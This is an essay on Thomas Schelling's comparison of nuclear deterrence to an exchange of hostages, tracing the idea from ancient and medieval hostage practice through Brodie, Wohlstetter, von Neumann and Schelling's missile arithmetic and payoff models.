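# Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence as reciprocal hostage-holding

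## How hostages secured promises before nuclear weapons

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who turned to military strategy in the 1950s. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a stable balance of terror, in which each of two sides can devastate the other, is a modern and very large version of the old practice of exchanging hostages. In 1966 he added that a state gains the most from its power to hurt an adversary while it holds that power in reserve.

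A *hostage* is a person or thing that one party can harm and another values, so that its safety depends on the second party's conduct. A hostage need not be held captive. A king's son kept in a foreign castle is a hostage, and so are the inhabitants of a city within range of enemy missiles.

Someone who holds a hostage can practise *coercion*, which means getting an adversary to choose to comply by threatening harm that compliance would avoid. *Brute force* overcomes resistance without needing the adversary to choose anything. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), gives an example from unarmed combat. A blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail takes a hold that hurts when he resists and stops hurting when he comes along. *Deterrence* is coercion meant to stop an adversary from doing something he has not yet done.

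A *first strike* is an attack that opens a nuclear war, usually aimed at the other side's nuclear weapons. If it destroyed them all, the attacker's people would be out of danger and the victim would no longer hold them hostage. Schelling compares this to a gunfight in a Western town, where either man can kill the other but only the slower one dies. A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, which keeps the attacker's population hostage. *Counterforce targeting* means aiming at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons, and *city targeting* means aiming at its population and industry.

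### Hostages given and hostages seized

For most of its history, the word "hostage" more often meant a person handed over by his own side than a kidnapping victim, the sense most people now know from the news. *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* sorts 257 ancient incidents into exchanges, one-sided surrenders under a treaty, private contracts and seizures by force. Greek writers used one word, *homēros*, for all of these. The Latin *obses* seems to have covered only people handed over by agreement, and a Roman author describing a captive seized for leverage tended to write that the man was held "in place of" a hostage.

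Latin distinguishes hostages who are given from hostages who are seized, and the distinction is useful here. A party gives a hostage to back its own promise. It receives something in return, such as peace, an ally or a truce for talks, and expects the hostage back once it has kept the promise. A captor seizes a hostage to back a demand, and a victim who complies gets back only what was already his.

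Most of Schelling's own historical cases involve hostages who were seized. In one, which he takes from the military historian Lynn Montross, Genghis Khan at first followed the Mongol rule that a beaten enemy can never be a friend and must die for the victor's safety. Later he thought of driving captives in front of his army, women and children, old men and favourite sons, so that they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. Killing the defeated had been brute force, but marching them ahead of the army coerced people he had not yet fought. Schelling writes that hostages "represent the power to hurt in its purest form."

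The case of Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, shows how hostages can cancel a military advantage. Athenian exiles, with Spartan help, besieged him on the Acropolis, where he had a strong position and plenty of food and drink. Herodotus, whom Schelling quotes in a footnote, thought the besiegers would have persevered for a while and then gone home. But the besiegers caught the defenders' children being smuggled out of the country. Although their position and supplies were unchanged, the defenders accepted terms to get the children back and agreed to leave Attica within five days.

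Julius Caesar's practice in Gaul falls between giving and taking hostages. Caesar ruled largely by the threat of punitive expeditions, and he liked to keep several hundred hostages from the tribes he did not trust so that, as Schelling puts it, his threat did not depend on marching into the countryside. The tribes agreed to hand these people over, but they did so as defeated peoples. Schelling does not mention that the practice could also provoke revolt. According to *The System of Hostage Regulations*, Caesar himself named resentment at the taking of children as hostages as a cause.

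Neither the Khan nor the besiegers of Hippias offered hostages of their own, and Caesar gave the Gauls none. The comparison with nuclear deterrence only fits exchanges, in which each side has the other's people in its power, and these were rarer. In the great majority of ancient cases, the weaker party gave hostages to the stronger and received none. Governments exchanged hostages when they were roughly equal in power, and no evidence survives that Rome ever did so as an equal partner.

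Perseus, king of Macedon, and Genthius, king of Illyria, exchanged hostages when they allied against Rome in 168 BC. Perseus first agreed to the preliminary terms. Genthius then swore his oath and sent his hostages with an envoy. Perseus swore his own oath, accepted the Illyrian hostages and sent Macedonian ones in return. Each step exposed one party a little further, and Perseus released the money he had promised, which Genthius could simply have kept, only after the other steps were complete. Two peoples of Gaul made a simpler exchange in 58 BC, when the Helvetii wanted to cross the land of the Sequani. The Helvetii gave hostages as a pledge to do no damage on the way, and the Sequani gave hostages as a pledge to let them pass.

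In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling, looking back on his book in 1993, grouped the exchange of hostages with other ways of securing promises. Ancient enemies also drank wine from the same glass, married their sons and daughters to each other, and met in public so that neither could easily massacre the other. These practices let people who do not trust each other make a deal, because each can see that the other would suffer from his own treachery.

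### When the giver broke his word

If hostages restrained those who gave them, a party planning to break its word should have tried to get its hostages back first, and the conclusion of the same Greco-Roman study collects several cases where this happened. In 441/0 BC the people of Samos overthrew the government that Athens had set up, then secretly removed their hostages from the island of Lemnos before going to open war with Athens. The study infers that they would not have broken with Athens if the rescue had failed. In 313 BC Asander, who governed Caria in Asia Minor, regretted a treaty with the general Antigonus, secretly got his brother out of custody and only then asked Antigonus' rivals for help. Malichus, a Judaean planning a revolt in the 40s BC, first tried to get his son out of Tyre. These rescue attempts are better evidence that hostages restrained people than treaties that name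 hostages, because the people involved took real risks to escape the restraint.

Aeneas Tacticus, a Greek writer on siege defence in the fourth century BC, advised a besieged city whose enemy held hostages to send the hostages' parents and close relatives away, or at least to give them little part in the defence. Otherwise, parents watching from the walls as their children died might betray the city. His advice assumes that holding hostages gives the enemy influence over particular people, and that a government can reduce that influence by keeping those people away from decisions.

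Yet many states revolted against Rome while it held their hostages. Ancient authors mention the hostages' plight in only five of these revolts and their fate in three. In 152 BC a Roman commander in Spain took a hundred horsemen as sureties for a truce, and when others of their people attacked him, he imprisoned the men and sold the horses. Carthage gave three hundred hostages before its last war with Rome. The Romans destroyed the city but kept the hostages in honourable custody for the rest of their lives. Sertorius, a Roman general at war with his own government, kept the sons of Iberian nobles at a school in Osca, and when their tribes deserted him, he killed some of the boys and sold others into slavery. The study finds that captors did not respond in any fixed way.

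Killing a state's hostages after it had revolted did not undo the revolt, and it freed the rebels from the one fear that still restrained them. A living hostage could still be used in bargaining. In 212 BC hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, escaped from Rome. The Romans caught them on the road, flogged them and threw them from the Tarpeian Rock. The anger of their friends and relatives led directly to both cities going over to Hannibal. But a holder who never killed hostages would teach the next giver that the threat was empty. Every holder faced this difficulty when a promise was broken, because threatening execution had been useful but carrying it out gained him nothing in the case at hand.

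*Hostages in the Middle Ages* (Kosto 2012), the standard modern work, describes how people gave hostages as guarantees for treaties, wartime undertakings and debts. The guarantee rested in principle on the threat to the hostage's life, but according to the publisher's summary, parties often broke their agreements and holders rarely executed anyone. Hostages appear in all kinds of medieval writing, as Bachrach notes in a review of a later collection of essays, but scholars paid them little attention before Kosto's book.

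One figure for how rarely holders killed their hostages is somewhat doubtful. The history blogger Beach Combing (2012), in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, credits Kosto with finding "about thirty cases from 1500" of such killings. If this means thirty out of fifteen hundred, the rate is 2 per cent. It could also mean thirty cases up to the year 1500, which gives no rate. The same post mistakes Richard I for Richard III and dates his killing of 2,700 Muslim hostages at Acre to 1199 instead of 1191. Even if the 2 per cent is right, it is a share of all hostages, including those whose families kept every promise. The chance of death after a breach, which a giver had to weigh, must have been higher.

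The records are also thin. Bennett and Weikert (2016) observe in *The State of Play* that a medieval hostage often appears in them only once, so nobody can say how many died unrecorded. They also warn against picturing a modern hostage crisis, because medieval hostageship was often a long-term social contract, similar to fostering a child in an ally's household or marrying off a daughter to seal a treaty. A king who paraded his hostages at court was displaying his rank. Even so, some holders starved or mutilated their hostages. The Danish prince Cnut disfigured those given to his father Swein after the oath they secured was broken. Beach Combing tells of Diarmait of Leinster, an Irish king who gave his son to Ruadri of Connacht as a hostage and then rebelled. Ruadri warned him the first time, and when Diarmait rebelled again, Ruadri sent him the boy's head.

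### The boy at Newbury

The best-known medieval hostage is William Marshal, who grew up to be regent of England. In around 1152, when William was about five, King Stephen besieged a castle near Newbury that belonged to William's father John, who supported the Empress Matilda in the civil war against Stephen. According to Berkshire History's *The Siege of 'Newbury Castle'*, which gives 1153 as the more likely date, the garrison beat off an assault and then, under blockade, asked for a truce to consult John. Stephen gave them a day. John wanted longer so that he could consult the Empress, and Stephen agreed on condition that John hand over one of his sons.

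John used the time to strengthen the castle. When King Stephen threatened to hang John's son William, John replied that he did not care, since he still had the "anvils and hammers" to forge finer sons. Stephen's men led the boy to the gallows, but the king could not bring himself to hang him.

The whole episode comes from one source, the *History of William Marshal*, a verse biography that William's family commissioned in the 1220s, after his death and some seventy years after the siege. The poet had every reason to make a good story of his hero's childhood. The bare facts (a siege, a truce, a boy handed over and spared) fit what historians know of the practice, but the father's exact words deserve much less confidence. The novelist Chadwick, in *Anvils and Hammers*, argues against taking the speech at face value. Beach Combing tells an almost identical tale of Caterina Sforza, a fifteenth-century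 Italian countess who is supposed to have told her enemies that she could make more children. Both parents may have thought of the same reply, or storytellers may have supplied it. John's conduct was also unusual for the time. The historian Thomas Asbridge, quoted in Get History's *William Marshal*, says that using one's children as diplomatic hostages was common in western Europe, but forsaking a child for military advantage was not.

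Even as a legend, the story is useful because it shows that a hostage can fail to secure a promise when the father does not care about the child or the captor is unwilling to harm him. If John did not care about William, holding the boy gave Stephen no leverage. But if John cared a great deal and judged that Stephen would never hang a small boy, he had good reason to claim that he did not care. Stephen could not tell which was true. Whatever he made of the speech, he was unwilling to carry out the only threat he had.

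### What makes a hostage good security

The economist Oliver Williamson used the old practice of giving hostages to explain business contracts. A firm that builds a plant to serve a single customer depends on that customer, who can reassure the firm by putting something of his own at risk. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) defines such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, and threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry, as unilateral attempts to pre-empt an advantage. This distinction resembles the Roman one between a hostage given and a captive seized. Schelling's balance of terror fits neither category neatly, because it is reciprocal but consists of threats between rivals.

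A hostage works like a bond, a pledge that the giver forfeits if he breaks his promise. The holder may cheat too, by keeping the hostage after the promise has been kept. A good hostage is therefore valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder, so that the holder is not tempted to keep it.

Suppose a lord would gain 10 by breaking a truce, and the neighbour who holds his hostage gains 6 for as long as the truce lasts. The neighbour can end the truce at any time by refusing to return the hostage, but he then loses the 6 and has only the hostage. The lord can send a chest of silver, a beloved son or a nephew he dislikes.

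| Hostage | Worth to the lord | Worth to the neighbour | Does the lord keep the truce? | Does the neighbour return the hostage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest of silver | 15 | 15 | Yes, 15 is more than 10 | No, 15 is more than 6 |
| Beloved son | 15 | 1 | Yes, 15 is more than 10 | Yes, 1 is less than 6 |
| Disliked nephew | 4 | 1 | No, 4 is less than 10 | Yes, 1 is less than 6 |

Only the son secures the truce from both sides. The silver binds the lord but gives his neighbour a reason to cheat, and the nephew binds neither of them. Holders seem to have understood that a hostage had to matter to the side giving him up. According to *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, the receiving state in most ancient agreements probably set the number, age, sex and family connections of the hostages.

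The table assumes that a lord who breaks the truce is sure to lose his hostage. If he instead puts the chance of losing his son at one in two, the expected loss is 7.5, less than the 10 he stands to gain, and he attacks. The threat restrains him only if he thinks the chance is greater than two in three. At one in fifty, the doubtful 2 per cent figure for medieval hostages, a hostage would have to be worth more than 500 to him, fifty times the prize. This does not prove that medieval hostages were useless, because givers also feared prison, mutilation and disgrace, and because the lords who took the threat most seriously kept their word, so their sons came home and were not counted among the executions. The other half of Kosto's finding, that broken agreements were common, does count against them, although hostages worked well enough to stay in use for two thousand years.

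Social scientists have since studied hostage posting as a general aid to cooperation. They usually model it with the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could then profit by cheating him. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, starts with a very simple version in which the second player can bind himself by voluntarily posting a hostage, which makes it sensible for the first to rely on him. It then adds complications, including that a hostage can compensate the victim of a breach and that willingness to post one can signal what sort of person is offering it.

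Laboratory results only partly match the model. In one experiment, 216 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players could post hostages. In theory, they should do so whenever mutual posting is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing course alone. This condition proved necessary but not sufficient. Players reliably posted hostages and cooperated when doing so was also the cautious choice, the one with the least bad worst outcome. Charging players to post hostages deterred many of them, while attaching a bonus to the hostage made no difference. The players were students with small stakes, so their behavior may not match that of kings, but the result fits the elaborate order in which Perseus and Genthius proceeded,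 since people who give hostages want to know how they will fare if the other side cheats.

In all these arrangements, someone had to hand over the hostage or catch him. In the footnote about Hippias, Schelling remarks that when buzz bombs or nuclear weapons can kill children at long distance, nobody needs to catch them first. Because the holder never has the hostages in his possession, a father cannot steal his son back before attacking. Schelling adds that the bargaining is more complex if each side can hurt the other's children.

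## 1946 to 1960: the balance of terror described as an exchange of hostages

Just after the Second World War, many people thought the atomic bomb would favour whoever struck first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built it, called it a weapon for aggressors. The strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own would have gained little. Even the victor would suffer far more destruction than Germany had in defeat, and Brodie thought no victory was worth that. He therefore argued that the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate in kind, and that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them.

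Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough to deter an attack because the loss would be so large. The lord who pledged his son held back only if he thought the chance of losing him was greater than two in three. But if the loss is a thousand times the prize, any chance above one in a thousand is enough.

Brodie also looked for situations in which an aggressor would have little to fear. One was a monopoly on the bomb, which the United States had when he wrote. Another was an attack on a country that kept all its leaders in one place. Washington housed the president, everyone in line to succeed him and the top military commanders, so a single bomb there might throw the whole response into confusion.

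By the late 1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and most commentators assumed that neither could attack the other. Albert Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, thought they were badly mistaken. He directed studies of strategic air power at the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. He estimated that even if the Americans kept the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by the Russian missiles.

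Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the force that would be left after an attack. He listed six hurdles for such a force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences and destroy its target in spite of shelters or evacuation. Because the chances multiply, a bomber with a four-in-five chance at each of the last five hurdles would succeed only about a third of the time. Wohlstetter also corrected the popular belief that a third of American bombers were always in the air, ready to fight. In 1956 they flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs.

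Wohlstetter's fears about Soviet strength proved exaggerated, at least for the start of the 1960s. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, reports that American intelligence estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four operational intercontinental missiles. At that point, the Soviet force was the one a surprise attack might have wiped out. But Wohlstetter's distinction between the weapons a country has and those that would survive an attack did not depend on his forecast, and Schelling built on that distinction.

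### Why both gunfighters must be able to shoot back

*The Strategy of Conflict* ends, apart from its appendices, with the chapters *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* and *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*. Schelling makes the comparison with hostages in the second, a longer version of which he had published in 1959. He begins by asking why it matters who strikes first if either of two countries can obliterate the other, since nobody is much concerned with outliving the enemy by a day. It matters because the first blow might destroy the weapons the victim would use to reply. Two countries can therefore be equally strong and still in great danger. Their balance is stable only when neither can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

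In Schelling's gunfight, only the slower man dies, so even a man with no wish to fight has a reason to draw. He knows that his opponent has the same reason, and whoever survives can honestly plead self-defence. If each man were sure to live long enough after being shot to return fire accurately, the guns would be just as deadly, but drawing first would no longer save anyone. Each man could also wait to see whether the other was really reaching for his gun, just as a government with secure weapons can wait to see whether a blip on its radar is a false alarm.

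Schelling argued that two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. He also argued that moving each side's missiles farther from the other's would make them less accurate. This would not protect people in large cities, since a bomb that lands two or three miles off target still destroys much of a city, but it could save a missile in a concrete shelter and so preserve the threat of retaliation.

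### The missile arithmetic

Schelling used a simple calculation to show that having fewer weapons would not necessarily reduce the danger, though most people assumed it would. Suppose that a country can deter a first strike only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one target.

If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy half of them, which takes one shot at each. If it has 400, he must destroy three-quarters. One shot at each leaves 200, and a second shot at each of the original 400 leaves 100, so he needs 800 missiles. If it has 800, he needs three shots at each, or 2,400 missiles in all.

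| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Shots at each target | Missiles the attacker needs | Survivors if the attacker has only as many as the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 2 | 800 | 200 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 3 | 2,400 | 400 |

The attacker needs slightly more than these numbers to bring the survivors below 100. In general, against N missiles he needs N multiplied by the number of times N must be halved to reach 100. Each time the defender doubles his force, the attacker needs one more shot at every target, so the number of missiles he needs grows faster than the force he is attacking.

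For arms control, this means that a higher equal limit on missiles strengthens deterrence, because more missiles would survive an attack, and makes cheating harder. Under a limit of 200, a country with a few hidden missiles could bring the survivors below 100, whereas under a limit of 800 it would have to hide 1,600. Schelling added that with small forces an advantage of two or three to one might be enough for an attack with impunity, while with large ones it might take ten to one. The ten-to-one ratio fits an attacker who can tolerate about one surviving missile, since he would have to fire ten missiles at each of 1,024. It does not come from the example above, where the ratio would reach ten only at a limit of 102,400 missiles.

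One assumption behind the result, which Schelling put in a footnote, is that the attacker fires everything at once or, if he fires in rounds, cannot see which targets he has already hit. If he could see, he would not fire again at missiles he had destroyed. He would then need an average of two shots for each missile destroyed, or 600 shots against 400 missiles and 1,400 against 800. Large numbers would give the defender a much smaller advantage, because the attacker would always need less than twice the defender's force.

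Schelling also assumed that one missile could destroy at most one other. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles with three warheads that could be aimed at separate targets. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker with 400 missiles can aim three warheads at each of the defender's 400 missiles and leave about 50. Equal numbers no longer protect the defender unless each side has at least 800 missiles. Schelling called his calculation too simplified to be a strong argument for an arms race. He used it to make the narrower point that one must work through the particular case to tell whether more weapons or fewer would be safer.

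### Weapons that can only kill people

If the danger comes from threats to weapons, the usual judgement about which weapons are worst is backwards. A weapon that can hurt people but cannot damage the other side's striking force gives its owner no reason to strike first. Schelling calls it "profoundly defensive." His ideal example is an inaccurate missile with an extremely dirty warhead, hidden so well that no enemy could destroy it. It could kill nearly everyone in the enemy's country except the crews of the enemy's protected weapons, and its owner would lose nothing by waiting to use it.

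Some weapons are useful only if their owner strikes first. A bomber parked in the open may not survive an enemy attack, and a very accurate missile built to destroy other missiles in their shelters is of little use once those missiles have been launched. Such weapons tempt their owner to strike early. The enemy can see this and so has a reason to strike even earlier. Most weapons fall between these and weapons suited only to retaliation, and Schelling warned that banning everything with some value in a first strike might leave too little to retaliate with. He thought negotiators should start with provocatively exposed weapons.

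Missile submarines came close to Schelling's ideal, and he wanted both sides to have them. At the time they were hard to find, and their missiles could easily destroy cities but were not accurate enough to destroy sheltered missiles. The US Navy was urgently looking for a way to detect Soviet submarines, and Schelling agreed that it had to, if only to learn how to hide its own. But he thought Americans should also hope that no such way existed. He compared the navy to someone who has an agreement with a partner he does not trust and searches hard for a loophole because the partner is searching too, while hoping that there is none.

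For the same reason, Americans might benefit if Soviet weapons were safe from American attack, since the Soviet government would then have less reason to use them in a panic. Schelling even welcomed inventions that would make the surviving weapons deadlier to civilians. He quoted a later book by Brodie, who thought deterrence might call for "super-dirty bombs," so that an enemy would fear even the few that got through.

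Schelling was classifying weapons by the temptation to strike first. A weapon that can only kill civilians is "defensive" in this sense because it gives its owner no advantage from attacking another nuclear power first. The word fits less well outside that problem, since the owner can still use the weapon to threaten a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons.

### The hostage passage and its footnote

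To make this argument less strange, Schelling next writes that the balance of terror, if it is stable, is "simply a massive and modern version of an ancient institution: the exchange of hostages." In the past, a man who made a promise handed hostages to a partner who distrusted him. With modern weapons, a country could hold its enemy's women and children hostage from thousands of miles away. As long as each side clearly could destroy the other nation in reply to an attack, the two had a tacit understanding, backed by "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages."

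Schelling conceded that perhaps nobody would want to exchange so many hostages to secure one understanding with one enemy. But no court could award damages if either country broke their unwritten contract, so hostages might be the only way for enemies who distrusted each other to strike a bargain.

The comparison also explains why weapons aimed at other weapons are dangerous. The people of Samos took their hostages back from Lemnos before they went to war with Athens. A successful first strike on the enemy's weapons would likewise free the attacker's population from being held hostage, while the enemy's population would remain hostage because the attacker's remaining weapons could still destroy its cities.

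In a footnote, Schelling limits the comparison to major surprise attack. He says its implications for other questions, such as civil defence, depend on other dangers, including limited wars and mischief by a third country. A government might build shelters in case another country starts a war. Without the footnote's limit, a reader might take the shelters as a sign that the government is withdrawing its hostages and preparing to attack.

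In 1960 the dangers outside the footnote's limit included a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The United States hoped to deter such an attack by threatening nuclear war. If Soviet weapons were safe from an American first strike, carrying out that threat would be suicidal, so the Soviet government might not believe it. Some strategists therefore thought that two secure forces would only neutralize each other, and that America could not accept this because it had allies to protect.

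Schelling replied that threats of limited retaliation might become more believable as threats of unlimited retaliation became less so. When an all-out attack would clearly be suicidal, neither side is likely to mistake a small attack for the start of one, so a small attack is less dangerous to carry out. He admitted that a war of reprisals might still get out of control. Even on his own account, the exchange of hostages secured only the promise not to launch a major attack on the other country, and protecting allies required a different kind of threat.

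Schelling repeated the comparison that autumn in an article for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, but he now called a standoff between two retaliatory forces only "in some ways" equivalent to an exchange of hostages. The article puts more emphasis on distrust. He thought the two governments would find it hard to reach any real understanding unless each could openly admit that it did not trust the other. Ancient despots had done so by exchanging spies as well as hostages, so that each could get reliable information about the other.

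### How far the comparison holds

Schelling did not list the differences between nuclear deterrence and the old practice of exchanging hostages, but several of them affect his argument. The most obvious is that neither side hands anyone over. In terms of the Roman distinction, each side has seized the other's people by building weapons that can reach them, and the exchange is mutual only because both sides have done this.

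The argument is weaker because no hostages are handed over, so there are no agreed terms. Perseus and Genthius swore oaths before witnesses and knew what they had promised, but two governments with a tacit understanding may disagree about whether a blockade of Berlin breaks it. But neither government has to risk giving its hostages first. Williamson's worry that a holder would be tempted to keep valuable hostages for their own sake doesn't apply either, because a government gains nothing from the enemy's cities by being able to burn them.

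Like the young William Marshal, the inhabitants of those cities do not consent to being hostages. Consent bears on whether the practice is right, but much less on whether it works, which depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose.

It matters more that the hostages stay at home. Nobody could secretly remove the population of Moscow, but a government could try to evacuate its people. Brodie had considered in 1946 that an attacker might empty his cities at the moment he struck, so that retaliation would kill few people. If he started earlier, the enemy would see the evacuation and begin its own. In either case he would lose the cities themselves and the industry on which the survivors depended. Schelling also pointed out that people can shelter underground for only so long. An evacuation would therefore warn the enemy without saving everything the attacker valued, and in this respect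 nuclear hostages are held more securely than traditional ones.

A nuclear power's hold over its hostages, however, is less secure than that of a king who kept a boy in his castle. The king did not need a sophisticated weapon to harm the boy. A nuclear power can harm the enemy's people only as long as its own weapons survive, so it must convince the enemy that they exist without revealing where they are. Schelling saw that inspection could make this harder. For example, hurricane winds had once disabled a very large part of the American bomber force. He thought it much better for an enemy to know that such things happened occasionally than to know that one had happened that morning.

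The leaders who decide on war may themselves be among the hostages, whereas medieval lords usually pledged their sons and nephews. A president who starts a nuclear war may die in it with his family, which should make him more careful even if he cares little for the people he governs. But if the leaders live within reach of the enemy's missiles, the enemy may hope to kill them before they can order retaliation, as Brodie feared for Washington. A bunker would help them give that order, but they would no longer be hostages.

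Nuclear hostages can also die when nobody has broken a promise. A medieval holder could take weeks to find out whether a lord had really rebelled. Schelling quotes a warning from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that meteors and electronic interference appear on Soviet radar screens too. If false alarms sent Soviet and American bombers toward each other's countries at the same time, the two fleets might notice each other over the Arctic and each conclude that a real attack had begun. Weapons that can survive an attack reduce this danger, because a government that can retaliate tomorrow does not have to decide within minutes. Schelling also wanted inspectors and communication links in place before any crisis, so that a country that was not attacking could prove it. The risk of a mistaken war seems to me one of the most serious weaknesses in the comparison, because holding hostages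 can deter only deliberate breaches.

### Was attack the rational choice?

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, drew the opposite conclusion and thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union at once. "If you say today at 5 o'clock," he argued, "I say why not 1 o'clock?" Field reconstructs his reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries could play only once. Attacking removes the threat for good if the enemy is going to wait, and it is better to hit him first if he is going to attack. Attack is therefore the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other side does.

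*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* starts from different payoffs. Schelling imagines a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. The numbers below are one side's payoffs.

| | The other side attacks | The other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| This side attacks | 0 | 0.5 |
| This side waits | −0.5 | 1 |

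Here the best reply to an opponent who waits is also to wait, so attack is not dominant. Schelling then adds a chance, P, that the opponent will attack even though he should not, through madness, accident or a misunderstanding of what he wants. Attacking is now worth 0.5 × (1 − P), and waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5 × P. The two are equal when P is one half. If P is 0.2, waiting is better, by 0.7 to 0.4. If P is 0.8, attacking is better, by 0.1 to −0.2, and when both sides are that unreliable they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

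More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and the victim loses the same amount, waiting is better as long as P is less than 1 − h. In that case, each side's fear of attack does not increase the other's, and the chance of war is no greater than the chance of madness or accident. If P is greater than 1 − h, both sides attack.

In von Neumann's case, h is greater than 1, so winning by surprise is better than peace and attack is the dominant strategy. Schelling answers that the two sides can change h. If an attack achieves surprise only some of the time, its value falls in proportion. If h is 1.2 and surprise is certain, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an attack achieves surprise only half the time, it is worth 0.6, and waiting is better as long as P is below 0.4. A country may therefore gain by making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed,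 or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two wary business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) argues instead that Schelling concluded the prisoner's dilemma was the most accurate model of the nuclear standoff, because the stakes were high and each side was uncertain of the other's intentions, and that he offered secure retaliatory forces as the solution. Schelling's chapter supports this reading only in part, because its first table becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when suspicion or the value of surprise is high enough. But Amadae also holds that by the late 1960s both countries had weapons that could survive a first strike, and that these weapons and the arms agreement that followed removed any trace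 of a prisoner's dilemma, which is close to what Schelling's model predicts.

Field goes too far in claiming that von Neumann was right as long as there was some possibility of destroying the enemy's weapons or his will to retaliate. Suppose that getting rid of the enemy for good is worth 2, peace is worth 1 and suffering his retaliation is worth −100. If the enemy is waiting, attacking is better than keeping the peace only when the attacker is more than 99 per cent sure that the enemy will not retaliate.

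Field's other objection is harder to answer. Once an attack has destroyed American cities, killing millions of Russians would not bring back any of the dead. A rational, self-interested victim would therefore have no reason to retaliate, however many of its missiles survived, and an attacker who believes he faces such a victim should expect no retaliation. Hostage-holders had the same problem, since they gained from threatening to execute a hostage but not from doing it.

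Brodie's point about probability offers a partial answer, since on the figures above even a one per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. An attacker would have to be extremely confident that his victims would stay calm and do nothing. Field thinks deterrence has succeeded partly because people often strike back even when they gain nothing by it. If he is right, the exchange of hostages can work because the holders are not the perfectly calculating players of von Neumann's argument.

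It is unclear from the historical record how much of the restraint came from fear of retaliation. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, so it held no American city hostage in Schelling's sense. Prominent people called for war or an ultimatum, but President Truman did not approve an attack. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the United States consider deliberately starting a war soon, but President Eisenhower rejected this. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces were small and disorganized, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a first strike. He estimated that between five and thirteen million Americans might die, and warned that a few surviving weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. The government rejected the plan.

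That decision fits the hostage account, since even a crippled enemy still held two great cities hostage. But the account does not explain the restraint of the late 1940s, and Field thinks a deeper inhibition was at work throughout. In September 1961 Schelling ran war games at Camp David with leading American strategists, including Kaysen and Henry Kissinger, on opposing teams. However hard he provoked them, neither team would use nuclear weapons.

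## 1966: the power to hurt and why it works when withheld

Six years after he compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages, Schelling published *Arms and Influence*, which asks more generally what a government can do with military force. If it is strong enough, it can take what it wants and keep what it has, whatever the enemy would prefer. It can also hurt people. Hurting them doesn't capture territory or stop an army, so it is useful only if somebody changes his behaviour to avoid it. *The Diplomacy of Violence* therefore treats the power to hurt as a kind of bargaining power.

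### Taking and hurting

Whether an attack is brute force or coercion often depends on its purpose. Schelling's example is the German offensive at Verdun in 1916, which killed enormous numbers of French soldiers. The offensive was brute force if the German commanders wanted to remove the French infantry as a military obstacle, but coercion if they wanted to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would give up. Prisons can also serve either purpose. A government that uses them to keep criminals off the streets measures its success by how many it locks up, but one that uses them as a threat succeeds when few people have to be locked up.

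One attack can also affect different people in different ways. During the first air raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that the inhabitants might panic. The bombs pressured Londoners to flee, but a few casualties would not change Churchill's decisions. For him, the raids caused inefficiency by damaging transport and making people late for work. Hurting a population coerces its government only if the government cares about the people or they can influence it.

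Schelling thought that opposing strengths can cancel each other but that pain cannot. Two equal armies facing each other across a border can keep each other from taking land. Missfeuding forces aimed at cities do not block each other this way. A hundred missiles aimed at Moscow do nothing to stop a hundred missiles flying toward New York, so both cities can be destroyed. A side too weak to win may still be able to hurt. The Jews in Palestine could not expel the British by force in the late 1940s, but their terrorism caused enough fear and frustration to influence the British decision. Schelling adds that the ability to hurt back may deter an opponent from carrying out a threat, but it does not reduce the suffering if the threat is carried out.

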